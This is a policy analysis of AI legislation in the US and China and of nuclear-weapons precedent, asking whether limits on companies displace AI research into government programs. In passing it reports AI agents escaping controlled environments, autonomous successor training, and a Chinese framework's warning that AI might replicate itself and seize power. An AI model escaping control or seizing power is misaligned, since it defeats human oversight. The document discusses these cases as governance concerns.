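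Building a successor is also not quite the same as modifying oneself. A model can design a new architecture, write the training code and launch the run without changing its own weights. Courts usually read criminal statutes narrowly, so a court might decide that such a model had not modified its own functions. If Casar wants to forbid autonomous successor training, the bill would be safer if it described that practice explicitly.

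The pause would stop autonomous training of successor models that need at least $10^{25}$ operations, as today's frontier models do. It would restrict automated AI research less, because much of that research consists of small experiments. During the pause, a company could have its existing models test thousands of algorithmic ideas in experiments far below the threshold, then use the best ideas once the department began operating. The precursor provisions might prevent this if they amount to a ban.

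Supporters of the bill inside the industry include a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who spoke for himself. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, called the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them after January 3, 2027. President Trump, who opposes such limits, could veto them.

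### Whether "person or entity" includes the Pentagon

The phrase "no person or entity" may not cover the government under American law. Courts presume that "person" excludes the federal government when Congress does not define the word. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default definitions for federal statutes, lists individuals, companies and other private bodies under "person" but not the government.

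The Supreme Court held firmly to this presumption in Return Mail v. Postal Service (2019). Return Mail owned a patent on a way of processing undeliverable letters and claimed that the Postal Service was using it. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent under a law that let "a person" other than the owner request a review. The Court ruled, six to three, that a federal agency was not a "person" and could not make the request. Overcoming the presumption takes some affirmative sign, in the text or its context, that Congress meant to include the government. The Postal Service pointed out that agencies can hold patents and that owners can sue the government for using theirs, but the majority thought this insufficient.

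In that case, the government lost a benefit because of the presumption. Where a law forbids something, the presumption would favor the government by exempting it, but the Court refused to exempt federal agents in Nardone v. United States (1937). The agents had tapped smugglers' telephones, and prosecutors argued that a statute under which "no person" could intercept and divulge messages did not apply to them. The Court accepted that general words may leave out the government where they would take away an established prerogative of the sovereign, or where applying them to officials would be absurd, as with a speed limit for a policeman chasing a criminal. It found that wiretapping fit neither exception, so the statute covered the agents.

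Developing weapons for national defense looks much more like an established government prerogative than wiretapping smugglers did. Executive branch lawyers have also long read general criminal laws as not covering officials who act with proper authority. Their view would probably decide the matter in practice, since the Justice Department would have to bring any prosecution and private parties would have little to sue over if the program were classified.

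"Entity" is a standard drafting term that appears to be there to cover firms of every legal form. A 2024 Senate bill on frontier AI defines a person as "an individual or entity", and the definition does not mention federal agencies (ETO AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024). Still, "entity" is a wider word than "person", and one could argue that Sanders and Casar added it to reach bodies that "person" leaves out.

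The rest of the Sanders–Casar bill seems aimed at companies. Entities that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", which could not apply to a federal agency such as the Air Force. According to Tom's Guide, the people who could go to prison are "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who act recklessly. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office on September 3, the sponsors said they wanted to stop "AI oligarchs" and hold Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to earlier promises to halt development if it became unsafe. Their summary and both of their press releases do not mention the military or the intelligence agencies. Unless the bill's definitions name federal agencies, a court would probably conclude that the ban does not apply to the Pentagon.

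The sponsors' two comparisons with nuclear weapons imply different limits on the government. They liken the 20-year prison term to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Those penalties come from the Atomic Energy Act, whose definition of "person" excludes the agency that makes the weapons. In an interview, though, Sanders cited the treaty that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev, which bound both governments. Casar's stated aim, that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful to control, needs limits that bind governments, as a treaty does. The bill would make international agreements official US policy, and American negotiators would struggle to persuade other countries to accept a ban that exempted the Pentagon.

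The sponsors have a stronger case on contractors. A private company is a person or entity no matter who pays it, so a general federal ban would bind it unless something else excused it. The Supreme Court considered a similar split between an agency and its contractor in Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez (2016), in which a marketing firm had sent recruiting text messages for the Navy. The federal law on unsolicited calls and messages did not bind the Navy, and the firm claimed to share the Navy's immunity. The Court rejected that claim because the plaintiff had evidence that the firm had broken both the law and the Navy's instructions.

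That leaves open what happens when a contractor follows its instructions exactly. An earlier decision, Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction (1940), protects a contractor who does what the government validly authorized. A company that trained a forbidden model on the Pentagon's orders would cite it. The government's opponents would answer that the Pentagon cannot validly authorize a private firm to do what Congress has forbidden. The Federal Communications Commission decided in 2016 that contractors acting for the federal government were not "persons" under the same law on calls, then reversed itself in 2020. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose head the president appoints, could also have to decide whether its law covers government contractors.

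Clear drafting would settle all of this. The Clean Air Act defines "person" to include "any agency, department, or instrumentality of the United States" along with its officers and employees. A separate section makes federal facilities follow the same pollution rules as private ones, and allows the president to exempt particular sources for limited periods when the country's paramount interest requires it. A superintelligence bill could borrow these provisions, name the Defense Department, the Energy Department's weapons laboratories and the intelligence agencies, and state that a government contract is no defense. Including the presidential exemption would make the bill easier to pass, but it would also let a president who thought that superintelligence would decide the contest with China exempt government projects from the ban.

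In the week the bill was introduced, Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," according to Roll Call. The objections to the bill in the Roll Call and Los Angeles Times stories are about China and the difficulty of passing it. Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Neither story mentions anyone asking whether the Pentagon would also have to stop.

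### How much research the ban could move

The Sanders–Casar bill is a much better test of the displacement claim than SB 53 or the European rules, because it would stop a great deal of company research (a large $\Delta C$ in the notation of the displacement test). If even a small fraction of that research moved into classified laboratories, it would be a substantial program.

The effect of the pause would depend on its length. It would last until a cabinet department that does not yet exist was fully staffed, and a hostile president could prolong it by leaving posts empty. A company can keep its researchers busy on safety work for a few months, but over several years some would leave and its machines would sit partly idle. A security agency offering lawful work on frontier models could then recruit people and obtain computing power more easily. This is the most plausible route from a civilian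 limit to a state program, and a bill that exempted agencies and their contractors would not block it.

If the ban bound contractors but not agencies, moving the research into state programs would be much harder. The government would have to hire the researchers itself, on government salaries, and run the work in its own facilities. Private contractors operate nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, so using those would not avoid the ban. The ban on distribution would also stop a company from selling the Pentagon a finished system. Whether the ban covers contractors therefore matters more for displacement than whether it covers agencies, although critics of limits usually talk about the agencies.

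One of the bill's enforcement provisions could also move technology to the state. According to Tom's Guide, a violator's intellectual property and other assets could be subject to forfeiture, and forfeited property ordinarily goes to the federal government. The bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but it isn't clear that this would apply to training code, research results or a model that fell short of the definition. Requiring the department to destroy or seal such material would remove the risk.

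None of this has happened, since the bill is not law.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and "potential nationalization"

An older Senate bill would impose a milder limit but mentions state ownership directly. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment, according to Reason (2025). The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and a developer that refused to comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, the latest action LegisLetter records, and it too will lapse with the current Congress.

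Any requirement for approval before deployment misses internal use, so a developer could use a model for months to automate its research before asking to deploy it. An intelligence agency that built a model for its own analysts would not be deploying it to the public, and the presumption that "person" in a statute excludes the government would probably exempt the agency anyway unless the bill's definitions named agencies. Blumenthal has since warned about runaway AI at the Pentagon, but his bill puts its duties on developers such as OpenAI and xAI.

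The bill's passage on nationalization would have an Energy Department program study how likely AI systems are to reach superintelligence and recommend measures to Congress, "including potential nationalization". Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls this ominous. A recommendation would not give the government power to seize anything, and Congress would have to pass another law to act on it. Still, the passage supports the third version of the objection, in which the state takes over the companies, better than most of the evidence critics cite, because it shows that two senators who wanted to limit AI companies included public ownership among the options from the start.

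The prospect of superintelligence would trigger that option, however, and that prospect would exist without S. 2938. The testing program would have no reason to recommend a takeover unless it found signs of superintelligence, and in that case a government that had never limited AI developers would have the same motive to take control. The bill's own contribution would be to give the Energy Department detailed information about every leading model. The department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it is one of the few agencies that could plausibly host a state AI program. The information would make a takeover easier, but, like evaluators inside the companies, it would also make a panicked one less likely.

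In September 2026, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing cases in which AI agents had escaped from controlled environments, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. Narrower proposals from the same period include the AI Kill Switch Act and an August House bill on tracking self-improving AI. Whether such measures cover security agencies also depends on who counts as a developer, whether "person" includes a federal agency, and how contractors are treated. Congress would find it easier to include the agencies in a tracking rule than in a ban, because a duty to report, even to a closed committee, takes no capability away from the Pentagon. Proposals to regulate the Pentagon's own AI usually go into defense legislation.

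## China's AI rules and what they leave out

Most of China's AI rules cover only work that reaches the public in mainland China. Other work falls outside those rules, whether an army laboratory or a private company does it. The difference between how the rules treat the state and how they treat companies is therefore much smaller in China than in Europe, where legislators exempted the state because of its purpose, or in the United States, where the law tends to exempt it because of its status.

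### Services to the public

China's main rule for large language models is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies. The Measures took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or apply the technology without offering it to that public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the exclusion as covering "research and internal applications".

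The exclusion covers applying the technology as well as developing it, so the Chinese rules don't apply to a company that uses its own models internally to automate AI research. SB 53 does cover internal use, and the AI Act leaves the question open.

Suppose a Chinese developer runs a public chatbot and uses the model behind it to write code, design experiments and choose data for a successor. The company then uses the successor internally to start on a third model. The Measures cover the chatbot throughout, but not this research, because the company's employees are not the public. The Measures apply to the successor only once the company offers it to the public in mainland China, and never apply if the company offers it only abroad.

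Once a model launches, some of its provider's duties also cover how it was trained. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, select training data and generate models. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, inspectors can also make a provider explain the source and size of its training data and how its algorithms work. An honest answer might reveal that another model had done most of the design, but by then the new model would already exist and might have been doing research inside the company for months.

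It is less clear whether the rules cover companies that sell to other businesses. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) interprets the final text as covering only those who serve the public directly. But Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as providing the service, so a developer whose model reaches the public through another firm's app may still be a provider. A ministry or army that buys a model for its own staff is not the public in any ordinary sense. Under the AI Act, it is hard to tell whether delivering a model to a single ministry puts it on the market, but that question hardly arises in China.

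The other Chinese rules on AI services have similar triggers, which Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), in *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations*, set out for companies:

| Rules on | In force since | What brings a company under them |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Using algorithms to push online information to users in mainland China |
| Deep synthesis (AI-made text, voices, images and virtual people) | January 2023 | Providing an online information service with such content, or the technology behind one |
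| Content labeling | September 2025 | Providing AI-made content to users, or running a platform that distributes it |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Offering the public in mainland China continuing emotional interaction with a simulated personality |

The deep-synthesis rules reach furthest up the supply chain. They cover a firm that supplies the technology but has no users itself, though they apply only if someone is running an online service. The newest rules, on human-like interaction, are the narrowest. They target products such as AI companions and virtual relationships, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Xie and colleagues think ordinary work assistants fall outside these rules, so even a research agent sold to the public would probably not be covered.

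### Why regulators left development out

The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 had a wider scope than the final text. In PwC's translation, it applied to any company or person that "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the Chinese public. The final text dropped the reference to development and added the exclusion.

Some analysts see this change as industrial policy. Kawashima (2025), in the Japanese discussion paper *The Balance Point of "Regulation and Innovation" in China's Generative AI Regulation*, writes that the draft emphasized control from development through service, and that policy turned sharply toward innovation within three months. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Balance and Development*, credit public comments for the change. They think the exclusion greatly reduced the compliance burden on companies developing models and reassured firms that wanted to use generative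 AI in their own offices.

Others think the rules were always about what the public sees and reads. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who has traced how Chinese officials wrote them, considers control of information a central goal. The text supports this view well. The first duty in Article 4 is to uphold core socialist values and avoid content that incites subversion, and the safety assessment and filing requirements apply to services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people. A regulator concerned with public opinion has little reason to inspect a model the public can't use.

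The draft's wording favors Sheehan's explanation, because even the draft applied only to services offered to the public. A company that trained a successor model and kept it in-house could already have argued that the rules didn't cover it. Industrial policy better explains why the regulators later spelled out the exclusion. The two motives are compatible, and neither involves accommodating the military.

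### Rules that could reach internal research

The rules most likely to cover a company's internal research come from science policy. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued general measures on ethics review, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). In spring 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued a version for AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) includes an unofficial translation. Both sets of measures cover research that may raise ethical risks, for example to public order or to life and health, even if no product reaches the public.

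Under the AI measures, the leader of such a project applies to the company's own ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee must include experts in technology, ethics and law. It normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. Among other things, it considers whether users can control the system and intervene in it. It checks approved projects about once a year and can suspend or stop them.

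On paper, this controls internal research more tightly than SB 53 or the AI Act does, because the project needs approval and not just a report. A committee could refuse to let an AI system train its successor autonomously, on the grounds that nobody would be able to intervene.

In practice the company controls most of the process. The project leader first judges whether the work raises ethical risks, and the company appoints the committee, although the 2023 measures require some outside members. The system is probably closer to a hospital ethics board, which reviews its colleagues' research, than to the regulation of medicines, which is the comparison Geopolitechs makes.

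Outside experts must also review three kinds of development:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilize society;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

Training a successor model is not on the list, though a company's next chatbot model might still qualify as one that can influence opinion. The measures waive the outside review where a filing procedure for generative AI services already checks ethics. That procedure depends on a public launch, so a model that the company kept to itself would not get the waiver. Read literally, the measures would require outside experts to approve a model that no outsider would use, which officials probably did not intend.

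The industry and science ministries can change the list as they see fit. They could, without a new law, add a line on AI systems that train other AI systems. That would be the first Chinese civilian limit aimed at autonomous successor training.

Enforcement is at an early stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot in selected provinces, citing risks such as algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). The measures set no fines but refer to penalties in other laws.

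The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives regulators a basis for future rules but does not itself limit what a company may train. Jin Xin reports in *Promoting the Healthy Development of AI* (2026) that the new Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building computing infrastructure, improving ethics norms and strengthening safety supervision, and that the law also supports using AI to improve cybersecurity. Caixin Global (2025) reported that work on a single comprehensive AI law had stalled and that Beijing preferred a more flexible framework.

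China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, addresses loss of control over AI. The original version warned that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to seize power from humans. But companies are not required to follow the framework.

### The military's separate rules

The ethics rules apply to universities and research institutes as well as companies, with no special treatment for civilian state laboratories. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics reprinted the AI measures for its staff in a 2026 issue of its bulletin.

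The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, while civilian ministries answer to the State Council, the country's cabinet. The 2016 Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from the Commission, and the 2021 Data Security Law does the same for military data. Neither of these closing clauses mentions AI, but they reflect a division of authority that applies across the Chinese state, so regulators did not need a provision like Article 2(3) of the AI Act to exclude military laboratories from their rules.

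The ethics measures make this division somewhat less clear. The Commission's science and technology committee was one of the ten bodies that issued the 2023 version. That version does not exclude military research, and it requires outside review of some work, including highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations involving safety risks, a description that fits many weapons. But the measures assign supervision to provincial departments and State Council ministries, none of which commands a People's Liberation Army institute. Under the measures, matters involving national security and state secrets should follow the relevant laws. The army may apply the same principles through its own chain of command, but the measures do not require it to show civilians that it does.

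China has a small exemption gap. A company that wants to develop a highly autonomous system for dangerous situations needs approval from outside experts, while an army institute doing the same work is probably accountable only to others in the military.

Company research can still reach the armed forces through military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s and became chair of a new commission on it in 2017. The policy works through procurement, joint laboratories and cooperation between universities and state-owned arms manufacturers.

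The Chinese army can often get AI models by downloading them, because many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army's Academy of Military Science had adapted Llama, an American model from Meta, for military intelligence work. Leading Chinese developers also publish weights, which army institutes can download as easily as anyone else.

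Observers disagree about how far the Chinese companies themselves take part. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they "have been deeply involved in the Chinese military-industrial complex", and contrasts them with Anthropic, which has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. But in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, on its export blacklist after concluding that the company had helped to modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge who is right.

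Neither account supports the claim that limits on private developers push research into state security programs. The military-civil fusion commission was created five years before China's first rules on algorithms, so it cannot have been meant to continue research that those rules had stopped.

### State control over private laboratories

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterward that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not travel abroad freely. Travel controls like these help keep people and secrets in the country, but they do not show that the government decides what the researchers work on.

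The state also holds small stakes in some technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1 percent stake in a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The subsidiary held licenses for ByteDance's Chinese news and video apps, so the aim was probably to influence content, which fits Sheehan's account of the AI rules.

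The Cairo Review calls the overall pattern "state steering". Beijing can influence a laboratory through cybersecurity reviews, model filing, procurement, partnerships with state-owned companies and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to own one. The agency that oversees the largest state-owned companies is pressing them to invest more in computing, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan provides for government purchases of computing services and for evaluation of models. At the same time, the 2025 Private Economy Promotion Law reaffirms private firms' place in the economy.

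Computing power is probably the strongest of these levers over automated AI research. A company that depended on state data centers would find it hard to refuse conditions on their use, and the government could learn much about the company's training runs. This is an inference from the policies, which do not show that officials direct research inside private laboratories or have access to unreleased models.

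The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might take harder measures:

- One laboratory becomes indispensable while resisting state guidance.
- A model causes a major safety or political incident.
- A war or acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan.
- Chinese laboratories move their computing beyond the state's control, for example to clusters abroad.
- American or allied laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose incentives do not match the state's.

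Even then, the article predicts tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal takeover. It does not list a legal limit on Chinese companies' research among the conditions.

### What there is to displace

China's published rules stop almost no company research, so $\Delta C$ in the displacement test is close to zero. The clearest Chinese evidence of displacement would be a project that an ethics committee refused and an army institute then took up, but the committee's decision would be internal and the army's work probably secret.

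Chinese officials also regulate AI outside the published rules. An official can discourage a project in a private meeting, and a company that depends on state goodwill will usually comply. Beijing could therefore limit civilian AI research in ways that foreign lawyers could not find, and could move the work to a military institute just as quietly. The risk that research will move into state security programs comes more from this discretion than from the text of China's AI rules.

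Foreign limits could also affect what Beijing does. A limit that slowed American companies would make an American laboratory less likely to cross a dangerous threshold first, which should weaken one of Beijing's reasons to take closer control of Chinese laboratories. An American limit that exempted the Pentagon might have the opposite effect. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already treat the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will put national security ahead of a company's safety commitments. If American companies stopped while classified work continued, Beijing would have reason to assume the worst about that work and could respond with a state program of its own.

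## The Atomic Energy Act and the self-regulated nuclear weapons complex

American nuclear law is the precedent people most often cite for controlling a dangerous technology, and Sanders and Casar compared their bill's 20-year prison term to its penalties. There is also a long record of the government restricting everyone else and then running its own nuclear program without an outside regulator. That record is some evidence that state work is worse than company work, but much weaker evidence that limits on companies cause the state to do the work.

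### What the government took over in 1946

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project, a secret wartime program. After the war, Congress gave the work to the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian agency. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Commission the owner of all the country's "fissionable material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nobody else could own a plant able to make enough of it for a weapon, and anyone who already held some had to give up ownership in return for compensation. The act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing the material.

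The Act made it a crime for private persons to manufacture or acquire an atomic weapon, but Congress added that the ban did not "prohibit research activities in respect of military weapons". The Act is often said to have created a monopoly on weapons research too, which is slightly overstated. It also required the Commission to support research at universities and companies and to supply them with fissile material, though never enough for a bomb. A private weapons laboratory would still have made no progress, because it could not have obtained enough material for a bomb or learned what the government already knew.

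Congress controlled knowledge about atomic energy by creating a category called Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material and on using that material for power, except what the Commission cleared for publication. Even a physicist's private calculation was secret without an official having to classify it, and lawyers came to call such information "born secret". Disclosing it to injure the United States could bring the death penalty. Contractors and licensees had to keep it from any employee the FBI had not investigated. Arvin Quist, in a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only American statutes to set up a program for restricting information.

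The exemption was narrow. Congress defined "person" to include companies, universities, foreign governments and "the United States or any agency thereof", and left out only the Commission and its staff when carrying out their duties. The Army and Navy therefore counted as persons and needed the president's authorization to make an atomic weapon. This definition is much clearer than the "person or entity" of the Sanders–Casar bill, which probably doesn't include the Pentagon.

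The Commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year, and it had to keep a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed". But the president and the committee mostly wanted to know whether the country was getting its weapons. The Commission set its own health and safety standards, and no outside body could enforce them.

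### Licenses for companies but not for weapons plants

Eight years later, Congress replaced the law with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* because it wanted companies to build nuclear power stations. In the act's opening declaration, Congress described atomic energy as "capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". Companies could now own and run reactors with a license from the Commission, and after a change to the law in 1964 they could also own fissile material.

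The new definition of "person" covered any "Government agency other than the Commission", wording that remains in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for atomic energy law. Section 110, as printed in the U.S. Code, separately exempts contractors, who need no license to build or run a facility "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". The Defense Department and its contractors also need no license for certain military reactors. The EU's AI Act likewise treats defense contractors like ministries when they supply military AI systems.

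General Electric worked on both licensed and unlicensed reactors. From 1946 until the mid-1960s it ran the Hanford plutonium site, where the reactors needed no license. In the late 1950s it also built the Dresden power station in Illinois for an electricity company, and that station required a license.

In 1974 Congress split the Commission, largely because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the weapons plants ended up in the Energy Department. The split removed the conflict of interest for civilian power but not for weapons. The regulator's rules, as reproduced on FindLaw, do not count the Energy Department as a "person" who needs a license, except at a few facilities that Congress put under licensing, such as some long-term storage sites for high-level waste. The rules also let the department's contractors hold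 fissile material for it without a license under certain conditions.

### Contamination and the inquiries of the 1980s

Hanford made plutonium from 1944 until the late 1980s. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Hanford Cleanup* (2026) that 177 underground tanks there hold about 55 million gallons of hazardous and radioactive waste. Officials assume that 12 of the 43 older, single-walled tanks in three of the site's tank groups are leaking. The Energy Department began turning some of the waste into glass for safe burial only in 2025.

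The department's latest estimate, also from 2025, is that cleaning up the whole site will cost $364 billion to $589 billion and that active work will continue until 2086. It had already spent $65 billion, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*, and the end date was eight years later than in its estimate three years before. These figures are rough. In its fiscal 2024 accounts, the department put the liabilities of its cleanup office, which covers many other sites too, at a little over $417 billion (Nuclear Engineering International), less than the high estimate for Hanford alone. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) said the department's cost and schedule information needed to be more accurate.

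Secrecy hid the harm for decades. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment meant to help the United States detect Soviet plutonium plants, and they told nobody downwind. The public found out in 1986, after local groups and journalists had pressed the Energy Department to release about 19,000 pages of records.

The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 then prompted a closer look at the American weapons reactors. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to find safety problems, partly because its own staff knew less than they did. The committee recommended independent oversight. GAO estimated in July 1988 that repairing, modernizing and cleaning up the weapons complex would cost more than $100 billion. The low estimate for Hanford alone is now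 more than three times that, without adjusting for inflation. Later in 1988, congressional committees published an internal list of about thirty reactor incidents at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. The incidents went back to the 1950s, and the public had never heard of them. James Watkins, a retired admiral who became energy secretary in 1989, blamed a culture that had put weapons production ahead of safety and the environment.

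Self-regulation does not explain all of this. Hanford's first tanks date from the war, when neither government nor industry had good rules for such waste, and private chemical companies of the same period also left sites that were very expensive to clean up. Licensing did not guarantee good practice either. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed a private company to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel at West Valley, New York. The plant ran from 1966 to 1972 and left about 600,000 gallons of high-level liquid waste, most of which the public had to deal with.

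The West Valley company gave up in 1976 because it decided that meeting newer safety requirements would cost too much, while Hanford carried on for another decade. The lack of a regulator probably explains why the bad practices lasted so long better than it explains why they began. This is some evidence that state work is more dangerous, or less accountable, than company work. It offers limited reassurance about AI, because contamination builds up slowly and a dangerous training run might not leave decades for anyone to notice.

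### How outside law got in

Environmental groups were the first to seriously weaken the nuclear weapons complex's self-regulation. In 1983 the Energy Department admitted that its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which made parts for hydrogen bombs, had lost or could not account for roughly two million pounds of mercury. The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued Energy Secretary Donald Hodel under the federal hazardous-waste law of 1976.

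The federal hazardous waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, does not apply to activities under the Atomic Energy Act where it would be inconsistent with that Act. The Department of Energy argued that this exempted its Y-12 weapons plant. In LEAF v. Hodel (1984), the federal court in eastern Tennessee disagreed. It found that requiring the plant to get a permit for its chemical waste was consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and it held that the plant was also violating the Clean Water Act. In 1987 the department conceded that the hazardous waste law covered the chemical part of mixed chemical and radioactive waste, but it kept control of purely radioactive waste.

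This ruling affected the whole complex because most sites produced large amounts of chemical waste. States that ran their own hazardous-waste programs could now inspect weapons plants, and in 1989 Washington State and the federal Environmental Protection Agency signed a cleanup agreement with the Energy Department that set deadlines for Hanford. According to GAO, the latest version, from 2025, requires the department to empty 22 more tanks by 2040.

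Contractors were easier to punish than the Energy Department. In June 1989 FBI and environmental agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell International, which ran it for the government, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. No department official faced charges.

Ohio sought to fine the department itself for past violations at Fernald, a uranium plant near Cincinnati. In Department of Energy v. Ohio (1992), the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Congress had not clearly given up the federal government's immunity from such penalties. A state could ask a court to order the department to comply and seek fines to enforce that order, but it could not fine the department for past violations. The definition of "person" mattered here too, because the Court concluded that the United States was not a "person" under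 the penalty provisions.

Congress reversed much of the result within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 added federal agencies to the hazardous-waste law's definition of "person" and made them liable to fines, "whether punitive or coercive". It gave the Energy Department extra time for waste that was both chemical and radioactive, because too few plants could treat it. But the reform covered only hazardous waste, so the Court's reading of the Clean Water Act still stood.

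The hazardous-waste law also has a presidential exemption like the Clean Air Act's. In the 1990s, workers from Area 51, the Air Force's secret base near Groom Lake, Nevada, claimed in court that the base had burned toxic waste in open pits. In 1995, President Clinton exempted the base from any requirement under the hazardous-waste laws to reveal classified information about it, and he and his successors renewed the exemption. Presidents would probably first use a similar clause in a superintelligence ban to exempt the most secret sites, which are also the hardest for outsiders to check.

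In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to advise on nuclear safety rather than regulate it. The Board has up to five members, all experts whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its members and staff hold security clearances, inspect classified plants, and can subpoena witnesses and documents. When they find a problem, they send a recommendation to the energy secretary, who must accept or reject it and explain the decision publicly. The Board cannot shut a plant, issue a fine or refuse a license. If it thinks the danger is severe and imminent, it can take the matter to the president, who decides. The Board has no authority over the reactors that power Navy ships.

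The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has been more effective than its weak powers suggest. Energy secretaries accepted nearly all its early recommendations, including warnings in 1990 that chemicals in some Hanford tanks might explode, because Congress read the Board's reports and a public refusal was embarrassing. But the Board relied on the Department of Energy's cooperation for access. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed what the Board could see, and in 2019 Congress had to write into law the Board's right to prompt access to facilities, staff and information.

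The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the best precedent for cleared oversight of classified AI programs, because it showed that outsiders could inspect secret work without leaking it. Congress created it 42 years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, when several of the reactors it would have overseen had already shut down or were about to.

### Whether limits moved the work

None of this history shows displacement. The 1946 Act took over a weapons program that the government had started during the war, and there were no private bomb projects to forbid. The weapons research the limit stopped ($\Delta C$) was therefore close to zero, and nearly everything the state did afterward belongs to $S_0$, the work it would have done anyway. The Soviet test of 1949 and the arms race drove the later growth of the complex.

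Scientists had earlier imposed a limit on themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, recounts that from 1940 on, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers on fission so that Nazi Germany could not use them. One of the papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own faulty measurement, gave up on graphite and never got enough of the alternative, heavy water. Szilard had also drafted the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take an interest in chain reactions. The scientists who withheld their results were the same people asking the government to step in, so the bomb program fits the idea that warnings bring in the state better than the idea that rules do.

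Civilian nuclear power comes closer to being a case where limits on private companies moved research into government programs. Between 1946 and 1954 companies could not own power reactors, and the research went on in government laboratories or under government contracts. Some of that work might otherwise have been private, but probably not much, because once the law allowed companies in, they asked for subsidies and a limit on their liability for accidents. Congress granted the liability limit in 1957.

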